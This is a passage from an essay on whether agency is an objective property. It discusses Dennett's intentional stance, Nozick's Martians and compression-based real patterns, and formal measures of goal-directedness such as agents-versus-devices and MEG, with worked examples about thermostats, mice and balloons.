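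A thermostat responds to changes, but it is so simple that describing its mechanism is just as useful as describing it as an agent. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives an intentional description, in which the thermostat notices that the room is colder than 65 degrees, wants to bring it up to 65, and closes the switch because it believes this will warm the room. We could also say that the switch closes whenever the temperature falls below 65 degrees. Both descriptions are short and lead to the same predictions.

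Bennett contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. He doubts that a physiological description would show what these behaviours have in common that other behaviours lack. If he is right, someone who describes the animal as looking for food has noticed something that a list of its mechanisms would leave out.

Dennett imagines gradually turning the thermostat into a system of this kind. The simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties its "beliefs" to heat. Now suppose it can also see people shivering, listen to their complaints, and infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. We could no longer attach this machine to a train and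 expect it to work. A mechanical description would be very long, but we could still predict much of what the machine does from its goal of keeping the room warm. Dennett thinks no single step in this transition turns a mere mechanism into a believer.

### What would the Martians miss?

Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, and this reason seems to depend on the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians for whom the same would be true of people, because they understand us as thoroughly as engineers understand a thermostat. They could calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without ascribing a belief to anyone. If agency depends on needing the intentional stance, we would not be agents from their point of view.

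Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something that is objectively there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict the exact motions of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. He could have dialled with a different finger or chosen other words with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that all these movements are ways of placing the same order, they have missed a real pattern.

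He also imagines a Martian and a human competing to make predictions as they watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an enormous number of interactions, including how the car will slow down at a junction to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian without the concept of belief.

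The Martians could make up for some of this by calculating more. They could work out what would have happened if the broker had used another finger, and after enough cases they would discover that the broker's order mattered and the finger didn't. Dennett is therefore right that someone could predict every event and still not know which differences between events matter. His claim that the pattern can be described only from the intentional stance is less clear, because the Martians might find it through physics and name it themselves.

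Dennett points out a difficulty with his own story. A Martian who competes with a human already treats that human as having beliefs and wanting to win. He thinks any beings who observe, predict and communicate must take the intentional stance at least towards themselves, so they would have the concept even if they failed to apply it to us.

### When is a pattern real?

To answer Nozick fully, Dennett must define patterns so that they exist whether or not anyone needs them for prediction. In *Real Patterns*, he adopts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. A series that has a shorter description contains a pattern, even if nobody ever finds that description.

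For example, this series has 64 bits:

01010101 01000101 01010101 01010101 01010101 01011101 01010101 01010101

We can describe it as "01" repeated 32 times, except that bits 12 and 45 are wrong. Suppose stating the rule and the number of exceptions takes 20 bits in a code that the sender and receiver have agreed on. There are 64 positions, so identifying each exception takes 6 bits. The description then has 20 + 2 × 6 = 32 bits, half as many as the series, and the receiver can reconstruct the series exactly. With seven exceptions the description would have 62 bits, still slightly shorter than the series, but with eight it would have 68, and it would be better to send the series itself.

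A pattern can therefore be real even though it has exceptions, and it can be more or less pronounced. The website Geometry Matters shows a test by Tyler Millhouse in which a program compressed six checkerboard images with increasing amounts of noise. Each image was 65 kilobytes before compression. The compressed files were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes, so the program could not shrink the noisiest image at all.

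People also differ in which patterns they can see. Dennett's examples are frames of 900 black and white dots, in which five black bars are easy to see through moderate noise. Someone who saw the same data as a list of hexadecimal digits would probably think it random. The bars would still be there, because the data could be described more briefly than by listing every dot.

Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off. An observer could predict everything that happens on the grid from this one rule. But one could also build a computer out of moving groups of cells and program it to play chess. It might occupy about ten trillion cells, and a screen displaying it would be about three kilometres across. Someone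 using the physical stance would have to calculate trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand ticks to predict one move, while someone who knew it was a chess computer could look for the best move.

This example strengthens the reply to Nozick because the grid has no hidden causes and its physical description includes every event. An observer who knew every cell at every tick might still not realise that a game was being played. The amount of calculation the intentional stance saves also doesn't depend on how fast that observer can calculate.

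However, a short description need not be an intentional one. The lectern stays in the same place and the stone follows a parabola, so we can describe both briefly without mentioning beliefs or desires. Compression can show that a system's behaviour has a pattern, but to call it a pattern of agency we also have to compare the intentional description with other descriptions. Some researchers have tried to make that comparison mathematical.

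### How much of this depends on the observer?

Dennett holds that anyone is free to take the intentional stance or not. For example, a chess player can refuse to see the computer as an opponent and accept losing to it. But *True Believers* describes how well the stance would work, if someone took it, as "perfectly objective". Dennett adds that a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and that nothing further has to be true of its insides.

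Dennett calls this position a mild realism. It differs from the stronger view that agency exists only in the observer. Dennett attributes a similar view to the philosopher Richard Rorty, that the pattern of beliefs and desires is only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett objects that some ways of looking at things work and others don't. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart accurately represents the coast. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in human affairs, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. People do bet successfully on one another's beliefs and desires every day, such as when they arrange to meet for lunch.

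In a forum post, jbkjr combines parts of both views. jbkjr denies that agency is independent of the observer, as the stronger view does, but accepts that how well the stance models a system for a given observer is an objective fact. jbkjr goes further than Dennett by claiming that a system stops looking like an agent to someone who perfectly understands its mechanics, even if the stance remains useful as a shortcut. Dennett finds it intolerable that a thing could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one.

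Dennett leaves some choices to the observer. Suppose Jones and Brown each make 100 predictions about their friend Ella, using different accounts of what she believes and wants. They are both right in 85 cases and both wrong in 5. They disagree in the other 10, and each is right in 5 of those, so each is right 90 times in total. If their errors follow no pattern, neither can learn from the other's successes. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about whose account describes Ella's real beliefs, even if they disagreed about something as serious as whether she would kill herself. But some accounts are wrong, such as one that explains a shooting by supposing that Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

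In 1981, Dennett thought such ties had almost no practical importance for human beings, much as McCarthy expected rival assignments of beliefs to be rare. *Real Patterns* takes them more seriously. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's mind to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because Jones and Brown sometimes disagree about what will happen next, whereas switching temperature scales never changes a prediction.

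Philosophers who want a firmer realism look for something that produces the pattern. Jerry Fodor, for example, thought beliefs are real only if there are matching structures in the brain. Dennett answers that a clear pattern can result from many small causes that don't resemble it, so the success of the stance doesn't prove such structures exist. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism. He proposes a stricter test, in which a system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern.

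A system's inner workings matter most when its circumstances change. In a comment on jbkjr's post, Rohin Shah asks why anyone should expect a system that has so far acted like an agent to keep doing so in situations nobody has observed. jbkjr agrees that the stance alone can't answer this and that we would also need assumptions about how the system works. For animals, Dennett's answer is evolution, which gives us some reason to expect the mouse to take a fifth step even if we have never seen it do so. Evolution gives us no such reason for an AI model, so we would have to look at how developers trained it and what the training produced.

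## Can the better perspective be calculated?

Treating a system as an agent helps to predict a mouse but not a stone, and several researchers have tried to calculate when it helps. Every behaviour fits some goal, and usually a great many. This is a problem for the obvious method, which is to find the goal that best fits a system's behaviour and check how well it predicts what the system does.

### Why every behaviour fits some goal

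Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, try to infer the reward a system is pursuing from its behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot drives around a car park all day. It might get a reward for every parked car it passes, but its behaviour is also consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good, so this explanation fits anything the robot could do and can't be used to predict what it will do.

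McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study this problem in general in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system only by its policy, so its inner workings don't matter. At each step the system acts and receives a sensor value. An observer imagines an environment that takes in these actions and returns sensor values. At each step the environment also registers either a success or nothing, and the system never observes which.

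McGregor and colleagues call this combination a teleo-environment. Its rules represent what the observer takes the system to believe, and they can differ from the real world's rules. The observer takes the system to want at least one of the successes to occur. The observer may ascribe these beliefs and this goal to the system if no other policy would make success more probable. For example, someone watching a moth circle a lamp could say that it believes the lamp is the moon and is trying to fly straight.

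Some of these interpretations are trivial. The formal companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), describes a "doom environment" that never registers a success. Every policy there has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal, including that of a stone. An observer who interprets a system using this environment is saying that the system believes its situation is hopeless, which is consistent with anything it does. Every system therefore has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs.

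An interpretation is more informative if only one policy is optimal for it, because anyone who knows the ascribed goal and beliefs can then work out exactly what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such an interpretation if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing after the same history.

To see why it exists for a deterministic system, consider a thermostat that turns the heat on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. Suppose its environment can produce any temperature reading at any step. As long as the thermostat has followed its rule, each step has a 50 per cent chance of success. When it first breaks the rule, the environment turns into the doom environment. A thermostat that breaks the rule at the third step has had three chances, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. One that never breaks the rule succeeds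 with probability 1, so following the rule is the only optimal policy.

We also learn very little from this interpretation, in which the thermostat believes it has no chance of success unless it does exactly what it does. Rohin Shah's utility function for the twitching robot works the same way, since it rewards the robot for whatever the robot does anyway.

A system that acts at random can't have an interpretation of this kind. Suppose a toy at a junction turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. In some environment, a toy that always turned left would succeed with probability 0.6, and one that always turned right with probability 0.4. The random toy would succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so always turning left is better. If left and right were equally good, all three toys would tie. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the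 random toy is never the only optimal one.

The result changes if we compare only systems with limited memory. Suppose a driver must go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but can't tell the junctions apart or remember whether he has passed one. He fails if he always turns or never turns. If he tosses a coin at each junction, he succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best any driver with no memory can do. So acting at random can be the single best policy for a system with this limitation.

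In this framework, the beliefs we ascribe to a system also depend on its goal. Suppose the goal is to succeed at least once. The system's first step has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and leading to place X, and a 10 per cent chance of failing and leading to place Y. The system can't tell which place it is in. Action A would succeed only in X, and action B only in Y. If the system does A, its chance of achieving the goal stays at 90 per cent, because A helps only where it has already succeeded. If it does B, the chance rises to 100 per cent. The best policy is therefore to act as if it were certainly in Y, even though X is nine times as probable.

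McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some goal and some beliefs, so we can't identify agents by testing whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal. They describe this result as a no-go theorem of a kind. They also acknowledge that their framework provides no way to tell which interpretations are better, and suspect that the answer may involve limits such as the driver's lack of memory.

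We can also narrow the choice by assuming part of the answer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that we can't infer both a system's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. But if we know the goal, we can sometimes recover the model. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works.

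For example, suppose a program expects treatment B to cure 40 per cent of all patients, while treatment A works only in patients with a certain gene. Researchers gradually raise the proportion of patients with the gene, and the program switches from B to A when the proportion reaches half. If the program's only goal is to cure patients, it must expect A to cure 80 per cent of those with the gene, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But if it also counts A's side effects as a loss of 0.1 cures per patient, the same switch means it expects A to cure everyone with the gene, since 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4.

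### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) avoids the trivial goals by choosing in advance which goals to consider. It then compares two ways of describing a system. We can describe the system as a device by giving a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". We can also describe it as an agent by saying what it optimises, such as getting to a red balloon as quickly as possible, and working out its actions from that. These descriptions are formal counterparts of Dennett's physical and intentional stances.

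A system can be purely reactive and still be easier to describe as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. The network can play at a high level without searching through future moves. Describing it as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent only takes saying that it wants to win at go.

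The observer calculates how probable the system's actions would be if it were an agent, G, and how probable they would be if it were a device, D. If the observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left and right on a grid with walls and four balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses its next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. These have 24 possible combinations, and there are about 280 trillion fixed rules for responding to them. Described as an agent, the triangle is trying to reach one of the four balloons and usually makes the best move, with an unknown error rate. The ratios in this table follow from the log probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report.

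| What the triangle did | Better description | How much more probable it made the path |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million times |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million times |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 times |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 times |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | Agent, if agents can change goals | About 700 trillion times |
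| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 times |

Most of these results match what people would probably say. The slow route still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach, and a triangle that wasn't heading for it probably wouldn't have reached it. The experimenters could steer the triangle along any path they liked, so the calculation describes how a path looks, not whether anything inside the triangle represents a balloon.

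Two of the results depend heavily on what the observer was willing to consider. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, which Orseau and colleagues admit one might be tempted to attribute to the triangle that turned at walls. A triangle that really had this goal would therefore have fit the agent description just as badly. The triangle that changed balloons looks like an agent only if the observer allows agents to change goals. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the device description makes the path about a trillion times more probable than the agent description does.

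### Eight moves towards a balloon

The formulas are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose all four balloons are on the same line as the triangle, one far ahead of it and three behind. The triangle is already moving forwards, and it makes eight more forward moves through empty cells.

We start with the agent description. For any one balloon there is a single best move at each step and three wrong ones. If the triangle makes T moves and k of them are best moves, the probability of its path is

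1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × (1/3)^(T − k)

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. The first two factors come from averaging over every possible rate of error, and the last from choosing among the three wrong moves. For the balloon ahead, all eight moves are best moves, so the probability is 1/9, or about 0.111. For each balloon behind, all eight are wrong, so it is 1/9 × (1/3)^8, or about 0.000017. Each balloon is equally likely to be the goal, so we take the average:

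G = (0.111 + 3 × 0.000017) / 4 ≈ 0.028

As a device, the triangle is in the same situation at every step, with an empty cell in front and a forward move behind it. We don't know how likely a device is to make each of the four moves in this situation, so we average over all the possibilities. The formula gives

D = 3! × 8! / 11! = 1/165 ≈ 0.006

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.006), or about 0.82. If the triangle makes the same eight moves but all four balloons are behind it, G falls to 0.000017 and the probability to about 0.003.

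A ball rolling across the grid towards a balloon would also get 0.82, although nobody would think it wanted the balloon. Watching it roll further makes the mistake worse, since the probability rises to 0.95 after twenty moves. Moving the balloon to see whether the ball changes course would be more informative.

These probabilities depend on both the triangle and the observer's assumptions. The next table changes one assumption at a time, with the same eight moves and the balloon still ahead.

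| What the observer assumes | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|
| Agents and devices are equally likely, and there are four possible goals | 0.82 |
| Only one moving thing in ten is an agent | 0.34 |
| The balloon ahead is the only possible goal | 0.95 |
| There are 40 possible goals, 39 of them behind the triangle | 0.32 |
| Half of all devices simply keep going straight | 0.05 |

The last row describes an observer who knows something about how objects move. More evidence of the same kind would move this observer and the one in the first row further apart. After twenty straight moves, the first observer's probability rises from 0.82 to 0.95, while that of the observer who expects straight lines falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer. They call it a subjective probability and say it takes account of the observer's biases and background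 knowledge.

One could try to remove the observer's choices by considering every rule and goal that a computer could represent and weighting each by its simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. This would deal with most trivial goals, because a goal that amounts to "do exactly this" takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself and so would have no advantage over describing the system as a device.

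But this version also has a problem. Any agent is also a device whose rule is to work out the best action for a certain goal and then do it. The device description is longer than the agent description only by the length of a general planning program, which is the same for every goal. So however purposeful a system looks, the agent description's advantage over the device description is limited to a fixed factor.

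Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising devices for the time they take to compute, which would make a device that plans much less probable. However, their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for each bit in the description of a goal. This may well give sensible results, but the observer is then adjusting the weights to get them.

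### Measuring how goal-directed a mouse is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with chance instead of with a mechanical rule. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse sees the cheese and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To calculate how goal-directed the mouse is, we need four steps:

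1. Choose a possible goal and express it as a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies represent cheese-seekers of every level of skill.
3. Choose the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Subtract the score of someone who predicts by pure chance.

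In symbols, with π for the mouse's policy and U for the utility function, the measure is

MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | S) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here m is one of the policies from step 2, D is a decision, S is what the system observes before making it, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The logarithms are natural.

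In problems with a single decision, the policies from step 2 give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so a policy with a higher β pursues the goal more reliably. If β is log 2, going towards the cheese has a weight of 2 and going away has a weight of 1/2, so the policy goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. This policy matches the mouse best, and its score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. The score for choosing at random is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

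A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible value for one decision between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, the lowest possible value for any system. The highest possible value is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options in each, so with ten such decisions it would be about 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behaviour serves the goal, and a system that makes more decisions can provide more evidence.

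A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to happen by chance as always reaching it. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, by contrast, gives its lowest score to the reward-avoiding version of AIXI. For anyone who would rather treat avoidance as the opposite of pursuit, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

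The measure also works when we don't know the goal. The observer chooses a target, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and takes the highest score among all utility functions that depend only on that target. The mouse effectively has three possible utility functions, because it could prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it or be indifferent.

MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a simulated agent has to reach a goal square without being blown into a cliff. When they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. Its score for reaching the goal also fell when they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. More policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. But the score stayed higher when they took the agent's highest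 score across all goals that depended on its position. The agent had been heading for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour was good evidence for the narrower goal of reaching them.

Trivial goals become a problem again if the observer defines goals in terms of the system's own actions, because any deterministic system gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals that concern the state of the world. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore not be very insightful.

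The measure also can't always separate final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the mouse's movements affect whether it gets the cheese only by changing where it ends up. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for goals about its location as for goals about the cheese. An observer has the same problem with the robot that drives to its charger.

Finally, a score applies only to the circumstances in which the researcher measured it. Two systems with almost identical policies but different first moves may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the grid and get very different scores. Calculating a score also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour is not enough.

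### Missing cheese, a stone and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are variations on the example of the mouse and the cheese.

In one variation there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting it, even wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes every system goal-directed towards anything the system can't affect. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score possible here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed under the definition.

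They are right about the arithmetic, but a score of zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence for the goal. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say this doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The example still reveals a limitation, because a hungry mouse may search carefully for cheese that somebody has taken away. McGregor and colleagues' framework handles this case better, since an observer can attribute to the mouse a false belief that there is cheese to find.

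Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone. It can't move, so they say we can't distinguish its random behaviour from optimal behaviour. They accept that the proof about goals a system can't affect may already deal with this case. The measure's range also implies that the stone scores zero, because it has only one option and log 1 is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the method of Everitt and colleagues, which compares a system's performance with what its own abilities allow, might also help.

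Next, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's score is then zero, whether we model the two directions as leading to the same state or to different states that are equally good. They think the score depends on this choice of model. But if both directions have the same utility, only one average utility is achievable, and the most random policy that achieves it is to choose a direction by chance. The score could be higher only if the goal distinguished the two outcomes, for example by counting how quickly the mouse falls in.

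Their objection about how finely we specify a goal is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. A tennis player may want to win a match or to win it by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could tell, in general, whether a system has a goal or the same goal with one more condition.

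We can sometimes tell two possible goals apart by changing the circumstances. Suppose all the cheese so far has been yellow. A mouse that always goes to it scores 0.69 both for reaching cheese and for reaching something yellow. We could put white cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other. If the mouse always goes to the sponge, the version of the measure with negative scores gives 0.69 for yellow things and −0.69 for cheese. The original version gives 0.69 for both, because consistently avoiding cheese also counts as goal-directed.

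Such tests can rule out particular goals, but we can always add another condition to a goal. The mouse may want yellow things only on days when nobody has whistled. We could test that condition, but we could not test every one like it, and two goals that never lead to different behaviour will always have the same score. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of penalising more complex utility functions, which would favour the goal without the whistling condition. This seems reasonable, but we would again have to choose how to weigh one description against another.

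In the last variation, two mice each decide where to go while watching the other. Each decision depends on the other, which creates a loop, and the causal models that MacDermott and colleagues use can't contain loops. Other models can represent such situations as games, but the researcher has to assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese must work out whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell.

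One reply is to split time into steps, so that each mouse responds to the other's previous move and the loop disappears. We can then treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's environment and calculate the first mouse's score in the usual way. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the score would apply only against that rival. If the second mouse learned to bluff, we would have to measure again. This is a serious difficulty for AI systems that deal with people and with one another, but it shows only that goal-directedness is hard to calculate when agents respond to each other, not that there is nothing to calculate.

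Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe how well a system fits a modelling framework rather than an underlying property of the system. Their case is strongest against anyone who expects a single number for how goal-directed a system is. It is weaker against the more modest claim that researchers who agree on a goal, the variables and the environment will get the same score and can be wrong about it. That claim leaves open whether agency is still a fact about the system when measuring it requires so much prior agreement.

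Another approach is to look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained other programs to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognisable trace in the weights.

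The experiment gives only weak support for this conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so the information about its task must be in them. To recover it, we could give the network examples from both tasks and see which ones it sorts correctly. This would show us what the network does, but many goals fit that behaviour, and we would still have to decide which one to ascribe to it.

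## If anything can be viewed as an agent, is agency still a fact about the system?

Every measure of agency so far has required an observer to choose something first, such as a list of possible goals or a set of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no measure can avoid this. In their view, we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

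Abel and colleagues adapt a definition from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be a source of activity, and regulate that activity according to some goal or norm. Abel and colleagues split the last condition in two, so that having a goal is separate from adapting one's behaviour to reach it.

### Four choices about a thermostat

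Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. An observer has to make four choices before deciding whether the thermostat is an agent.

| Choice | In favour of agency | Against agency |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary: what belongs to the system | The box on the wall, which acts on the boiler and the room | The box, boiler and room together, which have little outside them to act on |
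| Source of action: which causes to include | The temperature, the switch and the dial setting | Only the temperature and the switch |
| Goal: what counts as having one | Restoring the same state after many disturbances | Being easier to predict with a goal than without one |
| Adaptation: what counts as adapting | Any change in output when the input changes | A change in the rule that connects input to output |

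Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick to show that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings can move. The stick can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, someone studying a learning program could draw the boundary around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers. Some facts about the program, including which policy is best for it, depend on that choice.

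A bird is the source of its own flapping, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. The thermostat is harder to classify. If an observer considers only the temperature and the switch, cold air seems to push the switch as the ball pushes the wall. An observer who also considers the dial will notice that the heating would have stayed off in the same cold air if the dial had been set to 15, so something inside the thermostat also determines what it does.

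Since every behaviour fits some goal, the observer also needs a rule for deciding which goals count. Without one, we could say that even a broken thermostat that always outputs a target of 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. If the rule is that a goal must improve predictions, a working thermostat probably won't qualify either, because a short description of its mechanism lets us predict its behaviour just as well.

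Whether a thermostat adapts depends on what counts as adapting. If any change in output counts, it adapts every time the room cools. But it always responds to the same temperature in the same way, so it never adapts if only a change in the rule it follows counts.

An observer who makes every choice in the middle column will call the thermostat an agent. If the observer changes any of the last three choices, the thermostat no longer counts as one. Changing the boundary instead changes which system is being judged. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may therefore seem to be a different kind of choice, but they think their argument succeeds without it.

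Their claims about the four conditions are more cautious than their conclusion. They say that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, and that in some cases two plausible sets of variables lead to opposite verdicts. This shows that the verdict can change for some systems, but not that it changes for all. It might still be true in every reasonable frame that a person planning a holiday is an agent and a gas in a jar is not.

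### How agency compares with velocity

A property can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. If a passenger walks at 1 metre per second towards the front of a train travelling at 30 metres per second, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and someone on the platform who measured 25 would be wrong. Observers on the train and the platform can work out each other's figures by adding or subtracting 30, and they agree without any conversion on whether two passengers are getting closer together.

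*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the perspective rather than the system, so it couldn't be an objective feature of anything. This doesn't follow, because velocity is a relation between an object and a frame, and people can still be right or wrong about it. In the same way, two observers who state their frames can check each other's verdicts on whether the thermostat is an agent.

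However, nobody has found a rule that converts a verdict about agency in one frame into a verdict in another. Unlike the people on the train and the platform, the observers may also be using a word in two senses, as when one counts any change in output as adaptation and the other counts only a change of rule. Their disagreement is then more like a dispute about whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall, which depends on a chosen standard even though his height does not.

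Observers using different frames to judge whether a thermostat is an agent should still agree on what it would do in each possible situation, such as turning the heating on if the room fell to 18 degrees. Realists about agency think that some fact about how a system works or would behave makes it an agent, whatever standard anyone chooses, but they disagree about which fact.

### The thirsty lawn and the drinks machine

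The philosopher John Searle thought the important fact was whether a system has mental states of its own. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared a thirsty person with a lawn that people call thirsty because nobody has watered it. The person's thirst is intrinsic, meaning she has it whether or not anyone ascribes it to her. The lawn only behaves as if it were thirsty. Water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom, and Searle argued that if such behavior were enough for a mind, everything would have one.

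Searle had made a similar objection in 1980 to McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. The study of the mind, he wrote, starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that attributes beliefs to both fails to explain what it was supposed to explain.

Searle's distinction gives a sensible answer about the lawn, but it doesn't help much with an unfamiliar machine. He held that the brain's causal powers produce intrinsic mental states and that anything else would need equivalent powers to produce them, but he didn't specify which of the brain's powers he meant.

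Dennett replied that nothing has intrinsic mental states in Searle's sense. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he describes a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. It also accepts quarter-balboas from Panama because it can't tell the two coins apart. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter-balboa. If its owner moves it to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, it is right to accept them, although nothing inside it has changed. Whether it is right to accept a coin depends on the job someone has chosen it for.

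Dennett thought the same is true of people, with natural selection in place of the owner. He imagined someone who wants to survive for centuries in a frozen capsule and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot may have to make its own plans, but its goals ultimately come from its builder's. Our goals similarly come from natural selection, which shaped our ancestors in ways that helped their genes survive.

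This is a good argument that a goal can belong to a system even if it came from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the robot and the lawn are alike. The robot would move the capsule if a flood were coming and look for another source of power if its own ran out, whereas the lawn would just turn brown. So we can reject Searle's explanation of the difference and still think there is one.

### Goals that come from staying alive

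Barandiaran and colleagues also look for goals that belong to the system itself, but they find them in how an organism keeps itself going. They accept that observers can draw boundaries wherever they like. We can group a table, a pen, a lamp and a computer as a "workplace", although only our convenience unites them. But if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, being an agent too, would need another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings.

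Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and helps to sustain at least one other. Any process isolated from the network would tend to run down. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions build and repair the membrane, which keeps the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue.

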